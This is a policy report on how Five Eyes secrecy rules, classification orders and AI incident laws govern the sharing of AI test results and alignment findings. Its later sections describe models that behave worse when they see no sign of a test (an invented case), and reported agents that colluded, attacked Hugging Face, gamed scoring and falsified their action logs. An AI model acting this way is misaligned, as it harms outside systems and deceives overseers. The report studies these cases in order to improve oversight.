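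Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that GCHQ supplies to other public bodies, so outsiders cannot use the Act to obtain GCHQ's advice to AISI the way they eventually obtained NIST's correspondence about Dual EC. If GCHQ persuaded AISI to leave out a test, readers of the published results would probably not notice. AISI could reduce this problem without revealing any advice by stating in each report whether GCHQ helped design the test and whether AISI removed any results at GCHQ's request.

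## How AI findings pass between the Five Eyes

GCHQ also learns about AI from its foreign partners, above all the NSA. The five agencies exchange secrets under rules that the United States and Britain first agreed in 1946 for intercepted messages. In 2026 the allies also wanted things those rules were not written for, such as access to a company's AI model or the result of a test. In two of the three best-documented episodes that year, an American company or the US government decided what the allies could use, so the old rules hardly mattered.

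### What the UKUSA agreement requires

The United States and the United Kingdom signed the UKUSA Agreement on 5 March 1946, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. The NSA says they extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, and in 2010 the agency still called the agreement the foundation of their cooperation. The current text is secret. The version in the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) is a revision that the NSA and GCHQ informally settled in October 1956.

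That version covers communications intelligence, which is what an agency learns by intercepting and studying foreign communications. Each side sends the other its raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". Neither side may leave a subject out of this exchange unless the other agrees. But either side may withhold a method, such as a new way to break a cipher, when its "special interests so require", provided it tells the other side and describes what it is keeping back. The withholding side also decides whether its description is good enough.

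Neither the United States nor Britain may deal with a third country on these matters unless the other agrees. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were neither full parties nor third countries. An appendix in the text the NSA released let the directors of the NSA and GCHQ decide which technical material was relevant to the smaller partners' work. The partnership may have become more equal since then, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

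The ban on telling third parties appears in other agreements too. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes an American-British security agreement of 1961, which the group obtained through a lawsuit. Recipients of information under the agreement may not pass it to a third government without approval, or use it for any purpose other than the one given. Some governments count their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's permission to see what its own country's agency received.

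American documents also carry markings showing which foreigners may see them. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* explains that NOFORN bars release to any foreign government, allies included, unless the agency that produced the information consents. The alternative marking, REL TO, lists the countries that may receive the information. As with levels of secrecy, a single NOFORN paragraph keeps a whole report from Britain until someone writes a version without that paragraph.

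Originator control still binds an ally after the ally receives a document. Companion guidance from ODNI lets agencies apply this control to classified assessments of cybersecurity risks and vulnerabilities, a category that could easily include a test of an AI model's hacking ability.

### Why AI models and test results are different

An agency can give a partner a copy of an intercept without asking the people who sent the message, but an AI model belongs to its developer. The 1956 text covered a similar problem with machines. One agency could give, lend, sell or rent a machine to the other, but the recipient might still have to pay royalties to the owner. Under the 1961 agreement, recipients must respect trade secrets. The NSA therefore probably can't send GCHQ a copy of Mythos unless Anthropic agrees.

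AI test results are harder to check than intercepts. If the NSA mistranslates an intercepted message, GCHQ can have its own linguists check the original. An ally that receives only a model's score can't check it this way, because it lacks the test tasks and perhaps the model.

| What the NSA might share | Does the 1956 text cover it? | What an ally needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An intercepted message | Yes | The raw intercept, which the NSA also sends |
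| A new attack on a cipher | Yes, but the NSA may withhold it after giving notice | The mathematics, and people who can follow it |
| A company's AI model | No clear provision | The developer's permission and enough computing power |
| A model's score on a hacking test | No clear provision | The model, the tasks and the test conditions |

The agreement also forbids either side from giving information from intercepts to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents. Suppose the NSA overhears foreign hackers discussing a trick that defeats Claude's safeguards, and tells GCHQ. Under this rule, GCHQ might have to ask the NSA before warning Anthropic. The people who need to know about a foreign army's plans mostly work for the government, but a warning about an AI model has to reach the company that can fix it.

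ODNI's rules on foreign release apply only to intelligence. CAISI is a civilian body, so it could normally discuss an unclassified test with its foreign counterparts without considering NOFORN. A classified NSA test is much more likely to fall under these rules, so Executive Order 14409 probably made American results harder to share with allies as well as with the public.

### Eight weeks without Mythos

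Britain's AISI and, reportedly, the NSA had access to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement on 7 April 2026. The Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments had to wait until 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that each of these organisations had to meet security requirements first.

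Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that the government had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through its cyber security centre, Global News reported. The centre belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. The Australian Signals Directorate told Information Age that it welcomed the expansion.

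These three countries seem to have received no priority as Five Eyes members. Capital Brief, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that France, Germany, India, Japan and seven other countries outside the alliance joined at the same time, as did NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic did not name the new partners, but said it had worked on the expansion with the US government and others. It is unclear whether the company or the government caused the delay.

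Shared software reduced the harm from the delay. When an American company used Mythos to find a flaw in its software and issued a patch, Canadian users got the patch too. But Canada could not use Mythos on software that only its own government runs, such as a custom tax system. It also could not judge for itself how dangerous the model was, and had to rely on Anthropic, AISI's published tests and whatever the NSA chose to pass on.

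Vivek Chilukuri, commenting on the White House order, warned that allies might have to keep pleading with Silicon Valley and Washington for the tools they need to protect themselves. Chilukuri presumed that the order's "trusted partners", who get new models early, could include allies, but the order does not guarantee them anything.

### The ban on foreign nationals

Ten days after the allies got Mythos Preview, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government reported that the directive of 12 June applied inside and outside the United States, and mentioned no exception for allies. Taken literally, the directive covered an Australian engineer at Anthropic's offices and a GCHQ officer cleared to read the NSA's most secret intercepts.

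Anthropic paused both models for everyone. In Canada, Rieger wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) that the ban had drawn attention to who controls AI. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the US government to lift it, arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that security companies employ many foreign engineers, so a broad ban could split their teams and slow patching.

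The government had some reason to make the rule broad. A foreign spy can work through a company in a friendly country, and a rule based on citizenship is quicker to write than a list of safe organisations. But the Five Eyes agencies already clear each other's staff to handle secrets, which is a better way to identify trusted foreigners. Exempting cleared staff would have been simple, although it would not have helped the allies' hospitals and banks.

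An unnamed legal expert told Bloomberg Government that the ban could discourage developers from cooperating with the government if Anthropic believed official tests of its models were inaccurate. The allies had even less chance to challenge such tests, and if a test led to the ban, they lost access because of a result they may never have seen.

The US government restored access for American organisations first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), and Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) specifies that these partners were American. The restrictions ended on 1 July. Canada may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, since its cyber security centre still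 described itself as a participant in Project Glasswing on 24 June.

### What Britain learned in December

The weaknesses that AI models found in widely used encryption are much closer to what the UKUSA agreement was written to cover. An attack on a cipher is a codebreaking method, and the 1956 text requires the two sides to exchange such methods unless one gives notice that it is withholding something. In this case the NSA told Britain before the public knew which companies were involved.

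*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported a 3 December briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. Whitehouse said the centre had learned of the threat from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

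Originator control would explain Whitehouse's answer. British officials may have known a great deal, but the information was not theirs to release. A British bank could not find out from its own government's experts which of its systems to replace first, and the NSA has no duty to British banks.

Whitehouse said the discovery was "valid". GCHQ has mathematicians who could check such a claim, and mathematics is unusually easy to check because checkers need only the argument. It is not public whether GCHQ checked it or accepted the NSA's word. It is also unclear when Canada, Australia and New Zealand learned of the weaknesses, and whether they received the mathematics or only a warning.

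The two countries gave the public different advice. The NSA called for an immediate speed-up, while the NCSC kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority British systems to switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional". The two positions may be compatible, because the NSA was addressing a small group of secret networks and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had the new protection. But without the details, a British company could not judge whether the end of 2030 was still soon enough.

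NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advised organisations to prepare for faster changes in cryptography. An agile system lets its owner replace one cipher with another without redesigning the rest. This is sensible advice for people who do not know which cipher is weak, because agility helps whichever one it is.

### What the joint guidance contains

The alliance also publishes guidance for everyone. On 22 June 2026, while the ban on foreign nationals was still in force, the heads of its cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicted that within months rather than years, frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

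Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes the agencies as saying that AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the agencies addressed business leaders rather than engineers and urged them not to treat hacking as a purely technical problem. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* lists faster patching, tighter control over who can use a system, and preparation for incidents among the measures the agencies recommended.

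Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) added that defenders sometimes had hours to respond where they previously had days or weeks. It told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, separate their important systems, replace outdated ones, collect their logs in one place and test their recovery plans. These steps also work against human hackers, so an organisation loses little by following them even if the forecast is wrong.

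The Canadian statement omits the evidence, including how often any model succeeded in an attack, which systems the model attacked and how the testers measured its skill. AISI had published figures of this kind for Mythos Preview two months earlier. The statement warns about staff who use unapproved AI tools and systems that rely on inaccurate output, but not about a model that attacks outsiders on its own initiative. The following month, models at both OpenAI and AISI did this during tests.

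Five signatures can also make a forecast look better supported than it is. Suppose each agency had tested the models independently, with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five were wrong would be

0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.03 per cent

If four of them had accepted the fifth's result, the chance would still be 20 per cent. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had had Mythos Preview for less than three weeks when they signed. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the centre's head "joined her Five Eyes colleagues", which leaves open whether New Zealand had done any tests of its own. The forecast may well be right, and AISI's published results support its general direction, but readers should not count it as five separate findings.

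### The civilian network and its joint tests

Civilian AI institutes can compare results more openly. In November 2024 a group of them met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. New Zealand was the only Five Eyes country missing. The network later dropped "Safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

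American, British and Singaporean experts first jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents, with Britain leading the part on hacking.

Joint testing is slow and fairly modest work, but when two institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores, they can compare their instructions, time limits and software until they find the reason. Outsiders can join in when the model is open-weight. Exchanging only finished classified scores would not reveal why they differed.

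The open network's joint tests have mostly covered models already public, so they give no warning before a release. Its members also cannot use secret knowledge of foreign hackers in tests they share with countries outside the alliance. The network depends on what each government lets its institute contribute. After officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, the American contribution became harder to rely on, although the other members could continue without it.

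### What countries outside the alliance can learn

A country outside the Five Eyes can read the joint guidance and AISI's reports, and may be able to get a model from its developer. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). ENISA could then evaluate the model's hacking ability without the NSA's results, so in this respect it was better placed than an intelligence partner that had a secret score but no access to the model.

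Developers do not offer such access to every country. Kenya and Singapore belong to the civilian network, but neither is among the 15 countries the *Financial Times* named as receiving Mythos Preview in June. Their governments could ask Britain what it knew, but Britain would need American permission to pass on anything secret it had received from the NSA. AISI's own unclassified findings are easier to share, which is one reason for Britain to keep some of its testing independent of American secrets.

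### Whether smaller members can check an American result

Inside the alliance, a partner can do little with a bare score. Suppose the NSA reports that a model solved 30 of 40 secret tasks, or 75 per cent. New Zealand's agency obtains the model, writes 40 tasks of its own, and finds that the model solves 22, or 55 per cent. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 20 percentage points

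The gap could therefore be mostly luck. New Zealand could rule out luck by running many more tasks, but the gap might still exist because the NSA's tasks were easier or its tools better. New Zealand would need to see the NSA's tasks to learn whether the NSA had made a mistake.

Five Eyes agencies can let allies examine an AI test without giving them copies of it. The 1956 UKUSA text normally gives each side's liaison officers unrestricted access to the parts of the other's agency that produce intelligence, except areas with information it does not exchange. ODNI's DISPLAY ONLY marking covers material that a foreign official may view but not keep. A visiting specialist from Canada or New Zealand could watch an NSA test, read the tasks and ask for a few to be run again. It is not known whether any ally has done this with an AI model.

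Taking a partner's information on trust can have serious consequences. Privacy International describes how Canada gave the United States inaccurate intelligence about Maher Arar. American officials detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A government that trusted a partner's inaccurate risk score for an AI model might let its power companies use a dangerous model if the score was too low, or keep a useful one from its hospitals if it was too high.

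Britain is the ally best able to check shared findings, since it has GCHQ's mathematicians, AISI's testers and its own agreements with developers. Australia and Canada have large signals intelligence agencies and belong to the civilian network. New Zealand's agency is small, so its best chance of an independent view is to test a model that a developer provides directly. But the developers of the strongest models are mostly American, and in June 2026 a single order from Washington cut off that access.

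## What happens to an alignment finding or incident on a classified network

A discovery that a model behaves worse when nobody is checking matters to everyone who uses the model, unlike a classified score for hacking ability, which matters mostly to governments and a few companies. An intelligence agency is well placed to make such a discovery because it gives models real tasks that developers can only imitate. No agency has publicly reported one, so the example below applies real rules to an invented case.

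### An invented finding

A developer gives an agency a copy of its newest model. The agency retrains the copy on secret data, gives it a list of machines it may touch, and uses it to look for ways into foreign networks. Two analysts reviewing the logs notice that the model keeps to the list in exercises but sometimes touches other machines in real operations.

Real operations are harder than exercises, so this alone proves little. The analysts therefore take 400 tasks from past operations and run each one twice in a sealed copy of the network, once with an added sentence telling the model that it is in an exercise. The model leaves the list in 2 runs with the sentence and in 18 without it, or 0.5 and 4.5 per cent. The margin of error on the difference is

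1.96 × √(0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 400 + 0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 400) ≈ 2 percentage points

The gap is 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. In most of the 18 runs, the model had also written in its reasoning that the session looked real.

The developer would badly want to know this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes, and that misbehaviour confined to certain settings may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The analysts' document contains evidence of both, but the developer may never see it.

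### Which sentences are secret

In August, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the Obama administration's 2009 order on classification still applies. In March, ISOO (2026) had notified agencies that the order also covers what they put into AI systems.

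The order requires the analysts to show which portions of their report are classified and which are not. They might reasonably divide it like this:

| Part of the report | Classified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target networks and the secret training data | Yes | They reveal whom the agency spies on |
| The software flaws the model used | Yes | The targets could patch them |
| The operators' prompts and the session logs | Yes | They show how the agency works |
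| The developer's name | Perhaps | The contract may be secret |
| The counts, 2 and 18 out of 400 | Doubtful | They describe an agency tool, but no target or method |
| The statement that the model breaks limits more often when it sees no sign of a test | Doubtful | It describes how a commercial model behaves |

The agency could argue for classifying even the statement about behaviour, because it describes a weakness in a system that matters to national security. A foreign ministry that knew about the weakness could leave fake signs of a test on its servers and change how the agency's model behaved there. But the public version of the model may well have the same weakness, and the banks and hospitals that use it can't guard against a weakness they don't know about. The Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying information if there is "significant doubt about the need" to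 do so, which favours leaving the statement unclassified.

The order's other limits on classification are weaker than they seem. The ban on classifying information to conceal "violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" applies only when that is the official's purpose. If the model had broken into a hospital's computers, an official could classify the report to protect the operation, and the hospital would not know about the break-in. The protection for basic research would not cover a study of a spying tool, which obviously concerns national security.

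A presidential directive of 1985, NSDD-189, protects research more broadly. It states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that where national security requires control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it instead of restricting it informally. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, as did the Defense Department in 2010. However, its definition of fundamental research excludes "product utilization", which fairly describes an agency running a commercial model. A university team that used a federal grant to study the same behaviour in a public model would be much better protected than the analysts.

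### Who marks the report and who may read it

The analysts probably have no authority to classify information for the first time, but they may not need it, because agencies issue classification guides that list subjects and the marking each requires. If the guide lists the performance of AI tools as Secret, the analysts must mark the counts Secret even if they disagree. If the guide doesn't cover the counts and the analysts think they need protection, they must treat them as classified until the responsible agency decides. Analysts risk their careers by marking too little and are seldom criticized for marking too much, so they will probably classify the doubtful rows.

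If the developer has engineers at the agency, as Anthropic reportedly does at the NSA, a few of them may be able to read the full report. Each would need a clearance, access to the right compartment and a need to know about the operation. The head of the developer's alignment team might have none of these.

The engineers could not simply pass the news on. They might suggest a change to the training without giving the reason, but colleagues would want evidence before altering a model that millions of people use. The company might keep publishing a system card that some of its engineers know to be wrong.

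Any explanation for the behaviour probably lies in the developer's records of how it trained the original model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fix would address the cause. Very few people could look at both the training records and the agency's logs of what the model did. The analysts also can't send the logs to the developer's ordinary analysis tools, because ISOO's March notice bars agency staff from putting classified information into AI systems connected to the internet.

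### Removing the secrets

To tell anyone else, the agency has to produce a version without secrets, which then has to get past several people:

1. The analysts' managers give them time to write it.
2. Classification staff check each sentence, and whether the sentences reveal something when read together.
3. Other agencies give their consent if the report draws on material they marked for originator control. A partner such as GCHQ may be one of them.
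4. An official with the power to declassify approves any sentence that the analysts had marked as secret.
5. The developer checks for trade secrets, if its contract gives it that right.

Any of the five can stop or weaken the report. If each agreed 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree is

0.85<sup>5</sup> ≈ 44 per cent

If each took three weeks, even a successful report would take 15 weeks to arrive, and by then the developer might have trained another model in the same way.

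The order forbids retaliation against an analyst or cleared engineer who challenges the marking. The appeals panel's rulings bind the whole government unless the president overrules them, but the panel is slow. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Under new procedures, the panel will look for cases that could settle many others, and agencies must add its rulings to their classification guides. One ruling that a general description of a commercial model's behaviour is not secret could therefore help every later analyst.

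Agency heads have two other powers. They may release information that is still properly classified if the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure, and in an emergency they may give it to uncleared people to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the country. The emergency power would let an agency warn a developer's engineers within hours if the model were about to cause deaths. The hypothetical finding is less urgent, so its release would depend on the public-interest power, which is entirely at the agency head's discretion and gives nobody a right to go to court.

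### Whether incident-reporting laws apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The model in the example broke limits set by the agency, and the developer was not monitoring the network, so the model's behaviour probably falls outside this definition. The 15-day period also doesn't begin unless the developer learns of the behaviour.

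SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A secrecy clause in the agency's contract could therefore override the duty to report. Members of the public may also send reports to the state, but an analyst who sent a classified report would be committing a crime.

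New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, but the shorter deadline makes no difference if the developer does not know about the incident. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor without a clearance could check how the developer tests its public models but not what the agency's copy does. A state generally cannot impose such duties on a federal agency.

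The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so it does not apply to the agency's adapted copy. It still applies to the public version, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines as actual harms such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A pattern in 800 sealed runs harmed nobody, so the developer would not have to report it as an incident even if it knew about the pattern.

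Under these laws, what happens to a finding or incident depends almost entirely on the government's internal rules. The White House's June memorandum ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", by early September, but left the details open. The memorandum asks for the policy to be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, so officials could include a duty to tell the developer without asking Congress.

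### What outside investigators learned in the open

In July 2026 OpenAI had to explain why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. The three received transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR published the results four weeks after the two sides agreed on the terms.

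METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined an attack that they recognised was outside their task. They seemed to join mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, so the agents looked for ways to cheat.

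The agents thought an automated grader would read the record of their actions, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. Some of them therefore worked on ways to falsify the record, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small false entries. The investigators needed access to the agents' reasoning to learn this, because a count of successful attacks would not have shown it. They also needed permission to describe that reasoning in public.

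They also needed to be able to complain. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. To see whether anything important was still missing, the team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. It estimated that its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for a useful check. If 5 per cent of all messages came from missing transcripts, the chance that every message in the sample could still be traced would be

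0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.6 per cent

A cleared reviewer could run the same check on an agency's logs.

OpenAI set significant limits on the investigation. It ruled out questions about training, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix them. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. METR disclosed all this, so readers could take it into account.

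For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. An agency's cleared reviewer might reach a similar conclusion and have no right to publish it.

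An outside reviewer can still disagree publicly with a developer after heavy redaction. In November, to keep information from competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gave its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

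Outside review can also improve a developer's own search. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It found a fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Such a search can't include sessions on a classified network unless the agency runs it there.

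### Reproducing the behaviour without secrets

The analysts could avoid most of the release process by having a team, such as one at CAISI, repeat their experiment on public material. The team would build a network with invented names and publicly known flaws, give the developer's ordinary model a list of permitted machines, and run each task with and without the sentence about an exercise. If the same gap appeared, the team could publish everything, and the developer could look for the cause.

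A failed attempt would be hard to interpret. If the ordinary model left the list 4.5 per cent of the time, 50 runs would still miss the behaviour entirely about one time in ten:

0.955<sup>50</sup> ≈ 10 per cent

With 200 runs this chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. But more runs don't help if the model behaves well because it recognises the imitation network as a test. The agency's retraining might also have caused the behaviour, in which case the public model would not show it. A team could partly separate these explanations by retraining the public model on similar but harmless data.

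This remedy also depends on how the agency marks the statement about the model's behaviour. If the statement is Secret, so is any restatement of it, and the agency could accuse a cleared engineer who proposes the public experiment of leaking it. An agency can prevent this by adding a line to its classification guide that makes general descriptions of how a commercial model behaves unclassified, unless they reveal a target, a method or an unpatched flaw. This requires no new law, and ISOO could recommend the wording to every agency in a notice like the one it issued in March.

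### Summaries, cleared reviewers and a presumption of release

When nobody can reproduce the behaviour in public, an unclassified summary is the next best option. METR's table for Anthropic is a good template. The agency would give the number of runs, the kind of limit the model broke, which conditions affected the behaviour and whether it had retrained the model. It would also list the types of evidence it had withheld and state whether the conclusion depended on them. That would be enough for a developer to start work. If even the developer's name were secret, CAISI could send the summary to all the large developers. Developers might object that they cannot defend their products against evidence they are not allowed to see, which is a good reason to have somebody independent check the summary before release.

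Cleared reviewers could do this, and the SKIPJACK review showed that outsiders can examine secret work honestly if they state how much they checked themselves. They would need a lot of computing power. The Hugging Face team used about $400,000 worth of AI services to read its transcripts because there were far too many for three people. On a classified network, reviewers could use only the models approved for it, and one of these might be the model under suspicion. METR had a similar problem because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. An agency should therefore give reviewers a second model from another developer and enough time to read a random sample of the transcripts themselves.

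The June memorandum could help staff the review panel. It ordered officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside the government by early October, and to plan a secure test range for AI in national security work. If the reserve included alignment researchers who already had clearances, a review could begin within days. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed research centres to check the NSA's test standards, and their staff could join the panel too, as long as it also included people who do not depend on the agencies under review.

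A presumption of release would go further. The agency would have to send each alignment finding, with secrets removed, to the developer and CAISI within 30 days, and publish it 90 days later. It could hold back particular sentences only if a senior official gave written reasons. This borrows from the equities process for software flaws, which also starts from a preference for disclosure. The delay before publication would give the developer time to address the weakness before foreign spies or criminals could exploit it.

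One objection is that analysts might stop looking for misbehaviour, or stop recording it, if every finding created work and embarrassment for their agency. That would be harder if an inspector general regularly sampled sessions. An agency could also avoid the rule by calling a finding a performance problem. The NSA has already endorsed a more useful definition, in the October guidance on "control incidents". It covers the original sessions in which the model left its list, whatever the agency thinks the cause was. The rule would have to mention controlled experiments separately, because the guidance concerns real-world actions and the 18 runs took place in a sealed network.
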